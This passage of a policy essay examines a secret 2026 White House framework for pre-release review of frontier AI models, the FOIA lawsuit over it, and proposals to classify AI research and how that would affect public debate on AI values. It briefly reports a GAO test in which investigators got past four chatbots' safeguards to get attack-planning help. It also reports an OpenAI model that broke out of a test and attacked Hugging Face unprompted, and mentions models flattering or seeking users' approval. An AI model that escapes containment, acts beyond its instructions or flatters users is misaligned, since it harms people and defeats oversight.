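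Three days later Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on the government's own use of AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the memorandum directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", and to ensure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It also directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to help companies protect their data centers and models, possibly including through joint testing.

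The word "steerable" leaves open who steers the model, which the Pentagon and Anthropic were already fighting over in a contract dispute. Under the two documents, the NSA also judges how dangerous a model is, helps the developer protect it, and belongs to the group of agencies that want to use it. If the NSA delayed a model, an outsider could not easily tell which of these roles explained the delay.

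### An order to Anthropic and a request to OpenAI

In June Anthropic released a public version of Mythos with additional guardrails. The government then used an export-control order to make Anthropic take its Fable and Mythos models offline. Export controls restrict what a company may send abroad or share with foreigners, and a company that cannot sort its users by nationality may have to cut them all off. In the same month that it disclaimed any licensing system, the administration used a separate law to withdraw models that people were already using, which the narrow wording of section 3 allowed.

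At the government's request, OpenAI first offered its GPT-5.6 model only as a limited preview. Such a request is harder to refuse once the government has shown it can shut down a competitor's product. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the Anthropic suspension might affect "industry compliance" with the voluntary process.

Users could see that a model was no longer available or not yet available to them, but they had no published threshold for judging whether the government was right.

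### A framework for participants only

On August 3 a White House official said that the framework "was complete by the deadline". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The next day, officials went over it with industry staff. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three people familiar with the discussions who said the White House did not plan to release it. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that would learn the details.

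The order had not required this. It made the benchmarking process classified but left the White House free to publish the framework.

Smaller developers complained that they could not tell whether their next model might need a government review, while their largest competitors knew and could plan accordingly. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that officials had largely left developers of open-source models, which anyone can download, out of the preview. Allied governments faced similar uncertainty, because nobody outside the process knew whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework.

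### What the lawsuit revealed

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act. On September 1 it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. A state legislator and the editor of a technology policy magazine were among those who filed supporting declarations. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's reasons for suing.

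The government responded quickly to Protect Democracy's request, but the 132 pages it had produced by mid-September were nearly all redacted. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) could learn from them only that the director of the science office and the government's chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four items: the framework itself, the terms for companies joining a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, the documents naming the trusted partners, and the legal authority for the arrangement.

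On October 30 the government refused to release any of the framework, withholding 30 records totaling 60 pages. The fullest account of the refusal is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Bot Mutiny is a little-known website, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* independently confirms the main point. Because the government had to list the records for the court case, the refusal is the best public source on what exists.

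One record is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. Another is a May 24 draft of the executive order, with a discussion between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel about legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners that could have access to a covered model before its release.

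Those messages date from June 25 to September 17. If the list describes them correctly, officials were approving particular customers for a covered model five weeks before they finished writing the framework. The public debate in August was about future rules, but the government was already making such decisions.

The government claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also cited a 2015 law that protects cybersecurity information companies share with the government, commercial confidentiality, and the privacy of presidential and legal advice. Some of these grounds are stronger than others. The names of the trusted partners came from companies' confidential customer lists, so the companies and their customers have an obvious interest in keeping them private. The national security claim is harder to assess for the framework, because officials had gone over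 it with company staff in August. Perhaps those employees had clearances or saw a different version, or perhaps officials classified the document later.

The legal advice is the most awkward case. Lawyers must be able to advise a president in confidence, and courts generally protect such advice. But the government offered only a privileged draft as a record of its legal authority for the framework, and it has not produced a public legal argument.

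The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions* for the legal publication *Lawfare*. There is no sign that the White House has released the framework since. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions.

### Secret rules and open research

The Atomic Energy Act made a whole subject secret, so Howard Morland could break the law with his own article. Under the 2026 framework, the government uses ordinary classification to hide how it judges AI models, but the subject itself remains open. A university researcher who invents her own test of a model's hacking ability can publish the test and the scores, even if the test resembles the NSA's. Most AI research remains public, as do the documents in which the main developers state how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's model specification.

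| Subject | What an outsider can learn | What an outsider cannot learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The classified benchmark | It measures cyber capabilities | The tests, the threshold and the scores |
| Covered models | How any released model behaves | Which models the NSA has designated, unless someone discloses it |
| The framework | Its title, length and date | Its terms |
| Trusted partners | When officials sent the approvals | The names and how officials chose them |
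| Legal authority | The text of the order | The government's legal reasoning |
| AI value questions | Developers' value documents | Nothing that the order itself makes secret |

The last row covers questions about whom an AI system should obey, what it should refuse and whose interests it should serve. The order's benchmark measures none of these. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift in federal policy from safety, including the alignment of AI with human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. The government is paying less attention to values, which critics may regret, but it has also left the subject outside the secret process.

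Outsiders can also test released products. In the spring of 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, covertly tried to plan attacks with Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that they got past each product's safeguards in less than twelve hours and obtained usable information. Chemists in the 1950s could similarly measure fallout once it reached them. But outsiders can't test a model that the government has persuaded a company to hold back, and they may not know that it exists.

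### Licensing without a statute

Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, argues that classified benchmarks and a thirty-day window create a gate that companies cannot publicly challenge. A company could not dispute a classified assessment of its own model by publishing it. Even a law firm's advice to clients, Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), describes the order as voluntary in form but with "significant institutional architecture" behind it.

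"Licensing" overstates the order's legal force, because the order sets no penalty for refusing to take part. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review will have gaps if major developers stay out. Allen goes further than Conner and writes that the White House set up the process without any legal authority. This also seems overstated, since a president does not need a statute to ask companies for help. But Allen is more convincing about how the process works in practice. The executive branch is influencing which products companies can release and which customers get them first, and outsiders cannot check whether it treats competitors alike.

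That is the critics' best argument, because it does not depend on how dangerous the models are. Allen points out that the administration has a record of pressuring companies and has retaliated against an AI company for limiting the use of its technology. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel, told Marcus that rules known only to a few powerful people are "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". There is no public evidence that officials have abused the framework, but if they had favored one company, the evidence would probably be in the 28 messages.

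The White House declined to comment to Axios on its plan to keep the framework private, so the case for secrecy has come mostly from the order and the government's response to the lawsuit. Much of that case is reasonable. Publishing detailed hacking tests could show attackers what to try and might reveal what the NSA can do. Developers could also train their models on published test questions, which would make the scores useless. A public list of organizations with early access to a powerful hacking tool would show thieves where to look for it.

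None of this explains why the procedure has to be secret. An attacker gains very little from knowing how long a review takes, who takes part in the decision, or whether a company can ask for a second opinion. Defenders can reply that there is little to disclose, because officials wrote the framework in two months and may still be changing it. That was a fair answer in early August, but it is less convincing now that officials have spent months telling companies which partners could have a model, and a seven-page document is easy to revise in public.

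### The federal testing center and the White House Accord

The government's existing source of public test results was the Commerce Department's small AI testing center, which evaluated models before release and published its findings on their capabilities. While the new process was taking shape, the White House curbed the center with a directive in June, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By November the center had stopped publishing research and had no permanent leader. Two former officials said its staff now reported informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

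Some people think that moving closer to the president could bring more money and influence to the center, which has a budget of only $10 million a year. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had never guaranteed that the public would see test results. But Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter requiring "executive discretion and secrecy" (the AP's paraphrase). He thought this overshadowed risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

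The agencies can publish useful material when they want to. On October 16 the Commerce Department's standards institute, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten recommended practices for dealing with AI agents that take significant actions without instruction. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says the document advises companies to assume that their agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in the controls. It is hard to see why a seven-page procedure for reviewing models would help an attacker more than this guidance would.

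The administration's other main policy, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is public but has no enforcement mechanism. Trump, who called it "morally binding", signed it with the leaders of six technology companies on September 29. The same day, he ordered agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the accord's four layers of oversight: each company monitors its models during training and use, has an internal team check the monitoring, hires an outside auditor, and has an independent committee of its board review the audit reports.

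On December 3 the companies agreed to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and to aim for the board committees to meet by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These published commitments do not require a company to release its audits, so outsiders may not learn what an auditor found, though they will be able to find out whether a company hired one.

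### What Congress has asked for

No public record shows that the White House has given Congress the framework. In July the Congressional Research Service told members that the order did not define "covered frontier model" and left unclear who would do much of the technical work. In August Congress began asking why the testing center had stopped publishing its reports.

Senators have since made many requests, mostly about other matters. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote twice in the autumn to Jay Clayton, the head of Trump's AI task force. Their November letter called for better cyber defenses and security standards for AI agents, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026), which mentions no demand to publish the framework. Their priority is understandable during a run of cyberattacks, but they could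 not read the standards the executive branch was already using when they asked for new ones.

Congress could get the document more easily than Protect Democracy can. Agencies cannot use the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions to withhold information from Congress, and committees can receive classified papers in closed session. The president might still claim executive privilege. Democrats won both chambers in November and will control the committees from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the new majority's planned oversight topics. Maggie Hassan, the incoming chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has promised an early hearing on AI risks to infrastructure.

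It is less clear which committee would be responsible for frontier AI. Senator Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee on AI, like the one Congress once had for atomic energy, but he lost the contest for Senate Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer on December 1. In the House, some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a select panel to protect their own jurisdictions. A single committee would have a better chance of obtaining and understanding the framework. Senator Anderson's trouble with the Fermi reactor report suggests that members might then read the framework in confidence but be unable to discuss it with anyone it affects.

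### Public thresholds and classified tests

A compromise would keep the test methods classified but publish the threshold, the review procedure, and the result for each released model. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes a partly similar proposal from October. The government's standards institute would write safety standards, qualified testers and auditors would get the access they need, and developers would have to disclose serious risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly asks for "verifiable evidence" in place of "institutional faith".

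The GAO has already done something like this. It published its conclusions about the four AI platforms but withheld the prompts and methods that had defeated their safeguards, and it did not name individual platforms in the detailed findings. This let the companies dispute the findings in public. Anthropic objected that there were too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing the platforms, and the GAO agreed. OpenAI asked where some details of the plans had come from, since the investigators had also used outside sources. Readers now know how far they can rely on the tests, which they could not have learned from a classified score.

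The published threshold would need to describe what a model can do, because the public could not interpret a passing score on a secret test. Anthropic had already announced that Mythos could exploit flaws in major operating systems on its own, so a threshold written at that level of detail would give attackers little new information. A developer might try to keep its model just below the threshold, but it would have to do so without seeing the tests, and a model deliberately made worse at hacking is not obviously a bad result.

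Publishing a result could also expose a company's plans for an unreleased product, but the government could wait until the release date. Models that are never released are a harder problem, because there is no release date to wait for. Covering those models, and checking that the NSA applies its threshold fairly, would require an independent reviewer with a clearance and permission to report a conclusion. The order does not provide for one.

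## Proposals and legal routes for classifying AI research

Under the 2026 framework, the government keeps secret how it judges AI models, but researchers remain free to publish. Several writers think researchers should lose that freedom for the most dangerous work. These writers want to protect different things for different reasons, so a law that achieves one writer's aims might do little for another's.

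The idea of classifying AI research predates the current administration. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that AI companies were failing to protect their secrets from China, and he predicted that the government would take over the work within a few years. That November a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build human-level AI. In December the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said on a podcast that Biden administration officials had told him the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI. This is his account of a private conversation, and the administration never publicly proposed such a policy. Its 2023 order on AI required companies to report to the government but not to keep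 their research secret.

### Theft, misuse and dangerous results

The security case is mostly about theft. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025), an article in the online magazine War on the Rocks, argues that foreign intelligence services now target AI companies, which still protect themselves like ordinary technology firms. The article relies heavily on an April 2025 report by Gladstone AI, which had unusual access to the companies. The report described attacks that could paralyze a data center for less than $20,000, and a way to work out a small model's structure from the power its hardware uses.

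Arnold, who has written extensively about the harms of government secrecy, would leave low-risk models alone. He wants intermediate ones to be subject to public safety disclosures and to "state-enforced secrecy" for model weights, new algorithms and new designs. Companies building the riskiest models would need government-audited data centers and staff with security clearances, and a new classification system would treat the models and the methods of building them as state secrets. He thinks a full Manhattan Project for AI may not be necessary.

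His argument is strongest for weights. The Soviet Union needed years to build a bomb from stolen plans, but a thief who copies a model's weights can run the model as soon as he has enough chips. Guarding weights is therefore more like guarding plutonium than censoring an article, and it takes little from the public when the company never meant to release them. The argument is weaker for training methods, because they are ideas that an employee can carry to a new job and a rival can discover independently. Companies already have commercial reasons to hide both weights and methods, so a secrecy law would matter mainly when a company neglects security or wants to publish.

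People can misuse a dangerous model without stealing it if a company releases it. In the August 2026 essay *Locked Down*, Leicht warns that without intervention, open-source models on consumer hardware will eventually pose the same risks as today's frontier models.

Some researchers who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, want to restrict research results. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would limit the computing power available for training. That limit would fail if someone learned to train an equally capable model on so few chips that inspectors could easily miss them. The draft would therefore also prohibit some research that improves AI without using more computation, starting with national restrictions on publication and funding. A closely related text, If Anyone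 Builds It's *Article VIII*, separates "Controlled" from "Banned" research and lets an international body move the boundary between them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that high-risk organizations and researchers submit their results to the authorities before publishing.

These proposals cite the Atomic Energy Act, but their purpose is nearly the opposite. Congress made nuclear weapons research secret so that the United States could continue it without helping its rivals, whereas the treaty drafts are meant to stop the restricted AI research everywhere. Secrecy could even undermine the treaties. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also proposes outside tests of new models and concedes that these cannot work if development is entirely secret.

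Test methods are the only item on the list that the government already classifies. Semafor objected in August that nobody uses secret tests to approve medicines or check the safety of cars.

Others draw different lessons from the same dangers. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, wants a "threat fusion center" for AI, which would emphasize sharing information about threats over restricting it. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) praises the 1954 Act for opening nuclear technology to companies under one federal regulator. Leicht expects the government to impose tight controls on frontier AI whatever anyone argues, and worries most about how much power that will give to intelligence agencies and political appointees.

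### The available powers

| Route | What it could cover | Main limit | Could it bind an unwilling company today? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic Energy Act | Nuclear weapon information in a model's answers or weights | No other AI research | Yes, for nuclear information |
| Ordinary classification | Work under government contracts or in a government project | The company has to agree | No |
| Export controls | Foreigners' access to unpublished models, software and data | Published material is generally exempt | Yes |
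| Production and emergency powers | Reports to the government; some foreign transactions | They do not make research secret | Yes, within those limits |
| Invention secrecy order | The invention in a patent application | The inventor has to apply | Only if it seeks a patent |
| New born-secret statute | Whatever subjects Congress names | The First Amendment | No; Congress would have to pass it |

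### Nuclear information in a model

The born-secret law might already apply to AI. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model's explanation of how to build a nuclear bomb may well be Restricted Data, even if the model assembled it from public sources. The Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena the developer to evaluate the model's outputs, and the Attorney General could ask a court to stop a release.

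The consequences depend on who holds the model's weights. The developer of a closed model runs it on its own computers and can filter the answers, so perhaps only the dangerous answers would be secret. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Zhang and Henderson think that if users can retrieve nuclear secrets from such a model, its weights may be born secret as soon as training puts the information in them. The developer could create a restricted file without knowing it, and could not recall the copies after release.

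They suggest that the law might cover only the weights responsible for the nuclear information. That would be hard to apply, because researchers cannot yet reliably identify those weights among the billions of others. If the whole file of weights were Restricted Data, it is unclear how employees without clearances could lawfully keep working with it.

In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a review for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) describe how the Energy Department could build a licensing system on this basis. The department would issue a rule presuming that models which fail certain safety criteria can probably produce Restricted Data, and would then require permits for those models. They consider this somewhat unlikely without new legislation.

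One obstacle is the Act's "reason to believe" requirement. Bullock and colleagues doubt that the government could easily meet it in advance, but Zhang and Henderson think a court might find that a company's own warnings satisfy it. Anthropic, for example, wrote in October 2024 that it was "substantially closer" to models that might pose real nuclear, chemical and biological risks.

A company's general warning about future models seems too weak to show that it believed a particular release would help another country. But a company whose own tests had produced a workable bomb design would be in a much weaker legal position. The law would therefore give developers a reason not to test their models, or not to record the results. *The Progressive*'s editors had a similar problem after they asked the government to check their article.

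The department's 1998 rules, which leave decisions about private information to its two most senior officials, would probably slow any such case. On any reading, the Act covers only nuclear information, not a new training method, a hacking technique or the design of a virus.

Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and a procedure for smaller developers, which lack the large companies' private contacts with officials. They also question the whole approach, suggesting that if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets, it may be better to concentrate on later steps than on the information. For nuclear weapons, the obvious later step is getting plutonium or enriched uranium.

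### Contracts and a government project

Ordinary classification could cover the government's own AI research and any work it commissions. In March 2026 the press reported that the Pentagon planned to have companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The government could classify those versions, but ordinary classification would not cover the companies' commercial models or their other research.

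This route raises fewer constitutional problems because people who take secret work agree to the restrictions, whereas Howard Morland had never agreed to any. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book without submitting it for review. A government AI project could require the same promise from everyone who joined.

But a company can decline the work, though refusing may hurt its business. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over the use of Anthropic's models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government then designated the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic sued. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defense institute, treats this as an example of the US government using economic coercion to control frontier AI.

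Taking over an unwilling company would be much harder. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. Congress would also have to fund any project close to the scale of the Manhattan Project.

### Export controls and emergency powers

Export controls are currently the most practical way to restrict an unwilling company. The Commerce Department keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that need a license for some or all destinations. The list can include software and data, and showing a controlled item to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. Bullock and colleagues explain that the department can also write to a single company and require a license immediately, without a public comment period, if it thinks an export might serve a prohibited use. It sent such a letter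 to the chip maker Nvidia in August 2022.

The June 2026 order that took Anthropic's best models offline showed how far this power can go. The order barred even the company's foreign employees from using them, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights*, which cites a reportedly leaked text. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) says the shutdown lasted nineteen days.

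Export controls generally exempt software and data that are "published", meaning available to the public without restrictions on passing them on. A company might therefore need a license to share a method privately with a foreign firm, but not to publish it. The exemption protects university research and lets the government avoid most First Amendment disputes. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models but still exempted published weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

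Export rules also have a procedural advantage over the secret framework for frontier models. De Mooy points out that officials have published technical thresholds for decades, such as encryption key lengths, while keeping their assessment methods classified. Companies could use the published thresholds to tell when they needed a license.

Two other laws give presidents broad powers over industry, but neither is a secrecy law. The Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from companies and require them to fill its orders first. The Biden administration used it in 2023 to require developers to report how they trained powerful models and protected the weights. Bullock and colleagues think the government could in theory use the act to allocate chips only to companies that meet safety requirements, though no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War. The International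 Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block transactions with foreigners during a declared emergency. It exempts "informational materials", and no one knows whether a court would count model weights as such materials.

### A born-secret statute for AI

None of these powers would stop a university researcher from openly publishing a way to train a frontier model with a tenth of the usual computation, if she had no classified contract and was not applying for a patent. Making her method secret would require a new statute.

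Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, give the fullest legal analysis of such a statute. They call the policy sound but say they do not specifically endorse giving it priority. They conclude that no federal agency has authority to classify private AI research. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides a question of major economic or political importance. Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, so AI surely qualifies. They also think relying on the Defense Production Act instead would be too risky, because Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defense, not to restrict research.

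The Atomic Energy Act shows what clear permission could look like, because Congress named a subject and put one agency in charge of it. Mark and Scher call the Act an administrative precedent for this reason. It shows that Congress knows how to set up such a system, but not that the system is constitutional.

The proposal does not settle on one design. In some passages the research would be secret from its creation, and in others Congress would let agencies "classify different forms of research", which suggests that an official would first have to decide. Under the second design, a university researcher could discuss her method freely until an official classified it, whereas under the first she might already be breaking the law when she emailed a draft to a colleague.

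A born-secret law for AI would also need to define what it covers. Congress was able to define nuclear secrets by reference to weapons and a few unusual materials. But a better way to train a frontier model may be general mathematics that also improves weather forecasts, so a definition broad enough to cover it could take in much of statistics and computer science. A narrow definition would soon be out of date, because an agency revising its rules would normally face two White House reviews of up to 90 days each and a public comment period. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI regulators from much of this procedure. That would speed up rulemaking but give outsiders less chance to object to a bad definition.

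They also acknowledge that enforcement would be difficult. Building a bomb requires materials that are hard to get, while a person can start doing AI research, and share it, on a home computer. They cite Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman who leaked secret documents about the war in Ukraine that circulated in online chat rooms in 2023, as a sign of how hard secrets have become to contain. A government that cannot keep its own cleared staff from posting secrets would probably have more trouble with thousands of researchers who never asked for a clearance.

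The bills these writers discuss would not create anything like this. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which Arnold supports, would have the NSA write a security manual for AI systems. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which De Mooy describes, would require more disclosure, along with outside audits and security testing.

### What the government would have to prove

A law that forbids researchers to publish restricts speech, and Mark and Scher think the First Amendment protects academic AI research and probably commercial research as well. They treat model weights as a separate case. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, challenged the rules that required him to get a license before publishing an encryption program. A federal appeals court agreed in 1999 that source code, which programmers read and discuss, could be protected speech, but did not extend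 this to object code, which only computers read. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Weights seem closer to object code, because they consist of billions of parameters that people don't discuss individually.

If courts accept this distinction, model weights will be the easiest thing for the government to restrict, and they are also what it has the best reason to protect. It could control weights as a product but would have to meet a much higher standard to restrict a paper on how to train them. The distinction is imperfect, because a lawyer could argue that weights are inseparable from the text a model writes.

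An order blocking publication of the paper would be a prior restraint, so the government would have to meet the Pentagon Papers test of direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Irreparability is the easiest part to prove, because a published method can't be made secret again. Directness is harder, because somebody would have to read the paper, obtain chips, train a dangerous model and then misuse it or lose control of it, and an independent person might make a different choice at any of those steps. The damage would also be hard to call immediate if these steps took a year.

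Mark and Scher think the government would need hard evidence. In September 2025, they wrote that AI had not yet demonstrated destructive power similar to the hydrogen bomb's, which was already documented in 1979. Leicht describes a later incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face without instructions. A government lawyer would certainly mention this incident, but it doesn't show what would follow from publishing a single research paper.

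Judge Warren issued the 1979 injunction despite a similar gap in the evidence, and a judge who shared his view of the risks might do the same for AI. The Supreme Court has never approved that reasoning, so the government could not rely on it.

The government would have its best chance with a result people could use immediately, such as a simple way to make a widely downloaded model produce instructions for a biological weapon. Such results are a small part of AI research and do not include most of the training methods that Arnold and the treaty drafts would protect.

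Controls on releasing models would be easier to defend. Mark and Scher compare them to other licensing systems, which courts accept if the standards are clear, decisions are prompt, applicants can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal. For some of these controls, the government might need to show only an important public interest. Even under the stricter test, it could cite a 2010 Supreme Court decision that let Congress ban training designated terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution. The Court did not require proof that an attack on the United States was imminent.

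Criminal charges after publication would avoid the special rule against prior restraints, but a public trial might confirm the secret. Prosecutors have rarely used the Atomic Energy Act for leaks. When they charged Ben-Ami Kadish in 2008 with passing documents to Israel, some containing Restricted Data, they relied on the espionage laws instead.

A born-secret law for AI might work even if it would not survive a serious test in court. According to the international draft, most researchers want to be "law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens" and can be expected to avoid work that society no longer accepts. Universities and companies would probably tell their staff to comply long before a judge ruled on the law. In the nuclear case, the Pennsylvania physicists cut their chapter on the bomb without a court order.

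## What a born-secret law for AI would do to debate about AI values

The people who want to classify AI research mostly have training methods and model weights in mind. They do not propose to stop the public from discussing AI value questions, such as whom an AI system should obey and what it should refuse. A law about methods could restrict that discussion anyway. The argument that it would has four steps:

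1. Developers partly settle AI value questions in the training data, the reward signals and the weights.
2. A born-secret law would cover those materials.
3. Outsiders could then no longer check which values a developer had chosen.
4. The few people with clearances would therefore decide.

The first step needs some checking, because developers also make many value choices in plain text. The second step depends almost entirely on how Congress words the law, so it helps to draft a clause and apply it.

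### How developers give a model its values

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing the values they want their models to have. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that more capable systems need "a clear public framework" for their behavior. Anthropic wrote *Claude's Constitution* for the model itself to read. Its blog post *Claude's new constitution* explains why: a model that understands the reasons for the behavior its developer wants should cope better with situations that no rule anticipated. Anthropic keeps fixed rules, which it calls "hard constraints", for a few especially dangerous kinds of behavior.

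Writing a value document does not by itself change a model. A developer first trains the model to predict huge amounts of text, from which it picks up attitudes as well as facts. People or another AI model then judge which of the model's answers are better. The developer uses these judgments to train a reward model, a separate program that scores answers, and adjusts the main model's weights until its answers score well. If the value document tells the model to respect a user's own decisions, but the people comparing answers keep preferring more cautious ones, the finished model will probably be cautious, and nobody could learn why from the document. Anthropic accepts that Claude's behavior sometimes differs from what it intended, and promises to be open about this, for example in system cards, the reports it publishes with new models.

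The first step is right but incomplete, because developers also express values in usage policies, contracts, and the instructions a model receives at the start of a conversation. None of these is a training secret, and the largest public argument about AI values in 2026 was over two terms in a contract.

The value documents also leave some models out. Anthropic wrote its constitution for "mainline, general-access" models and acknowledges that some specialized ones do not fully fit it. Models that a company uses only internally, or gives to researchers without the usual refusals, may not fit it either. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* warns that a chatbot's admirable public spec would be little comfort if a more powerful internal model, which helped with the company's research and lobbying, had instructions to put OpenAI's interests first. It also points out that a company that has not committed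 to publishing its full spec could start keeping the real one secret next year without breaking any promise.

### A clause modelled on the 1946 definition

In 1946 Congress made secret "all data concerning" three nuclear subjects until the Commission found that particular data could safely be published. With AI terms in place of the nuclear ones, a hypothetical clause might read:

> "Restricted AI data" means all data concerning the design, training or utilization of frontier models, the production of model weights, or the use of model weights in automated systems. It excludes any data that the agency determines may be published without adversely affecting the common defense and security.

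The reward model would be the easiest item to classify under this clause because it is both a training tool and a set of weights, and either would make it secret. Special instructions for government users would fall under "utilization", the same term that covered the military's plans for atomic bombs.

Even a published value document would count as data concerning training, because developers train their models on it. The agency would surely release it, since anyone can already download it. Withdrawing it would be futile anyway. Zvi notes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the constitution and the discussion of it will spread through the training data of future models, including other companies' models, and that nobody can cleanly filter them out.

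The next revision is more of a problem because it would be secret from the first draft, and Anthropic would need permission to show it to anyone without a clearance. According to The Decoder, Anthropic sought feedback on the current constitution from experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology. Few theologians have a clearance, so consulting them again would usually require permission. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) also describes a revision based partly on outside comments.

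A born-secret law for AI would also cover test results. Suppose a tester finds that a model flatters its users although its value document requires honesty. Her results would become secret when she wrote them down, because they describe a frontier model in use, even if she did the whole test at home on a public product. The company would also need the agency's permission to publish the departures from its value document that it has promised to disclose.

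The fifth item on the list is a paper on interpretability, the study of a model's internal calculations. If researchers found that a model had learned to seek its users' approval rather than to help them, they would have learned something about its goals. A born-secret law would make that finding secret because it would also be data concerning the model's design and weights.

The last item is a proposal for public input, which has been tried. In 2023, for example, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and then trained a model on the rules that won support. A citizen who says only that such a panel should choose an AI system's values is giving an opinion, which is hardly "data". But if she explains how to turn the panel's votes into training examples, she has produced data concerning training.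 Under this clause, people who called for public input could not safely explain how a developer would act on it.

Nearly all of these results come from the words "all data concerning". The broad version would also have the most trouble with the First Amendment. A drafter who wanted only to stop rivals from copying the most capable models could write something much narrower:

> "Restricted AI data" means the weights of any model trained with more computation than a published threshold, and any technical method that would substantially reduce the computation needed to train such a model. It excludes statements of how a model should behave, findings about a model's behavior or goals, and the terms on which anyone may use a model.

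| Item | Broad clause | Narrow clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published value document | Secret until the agency releases it, because developers train on it | Open |
| Reward model | Secret, as a training tool and as weights | Secret if it exceeds the threshold |
| Test results showing departures from the document | Secret, as data on a model in use | Open |
| Interpretability paper on a model's goals | Secret, as data on design and weights | Findings open; some methods may be secret |
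| Special instructions for government users | Secret, as utilization | Outside the clause, but officials can still classify them |
| Proposal for public input | Secret if it includes a training method | Open, unless the method also saves a lot of computation |

The reward model may stay secret under either version. Developers often build one from a copy of a large language model, so it could easily exceed the threshold. Congress could exempt reward models, but there is a security reason to protect them, since a rival could use a good one to train its own system.

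It is less clear whether the law would cover the interpretability paper. Its findings are open, but a technique that shows which parts of a model do useful work might also show how to train the next one more cheaply. The author would have to judge this for herself as soon as she had the idea, and a cautious university might tell her to leave the technique out. Readers would then be unable to check her claim about the model's goals.

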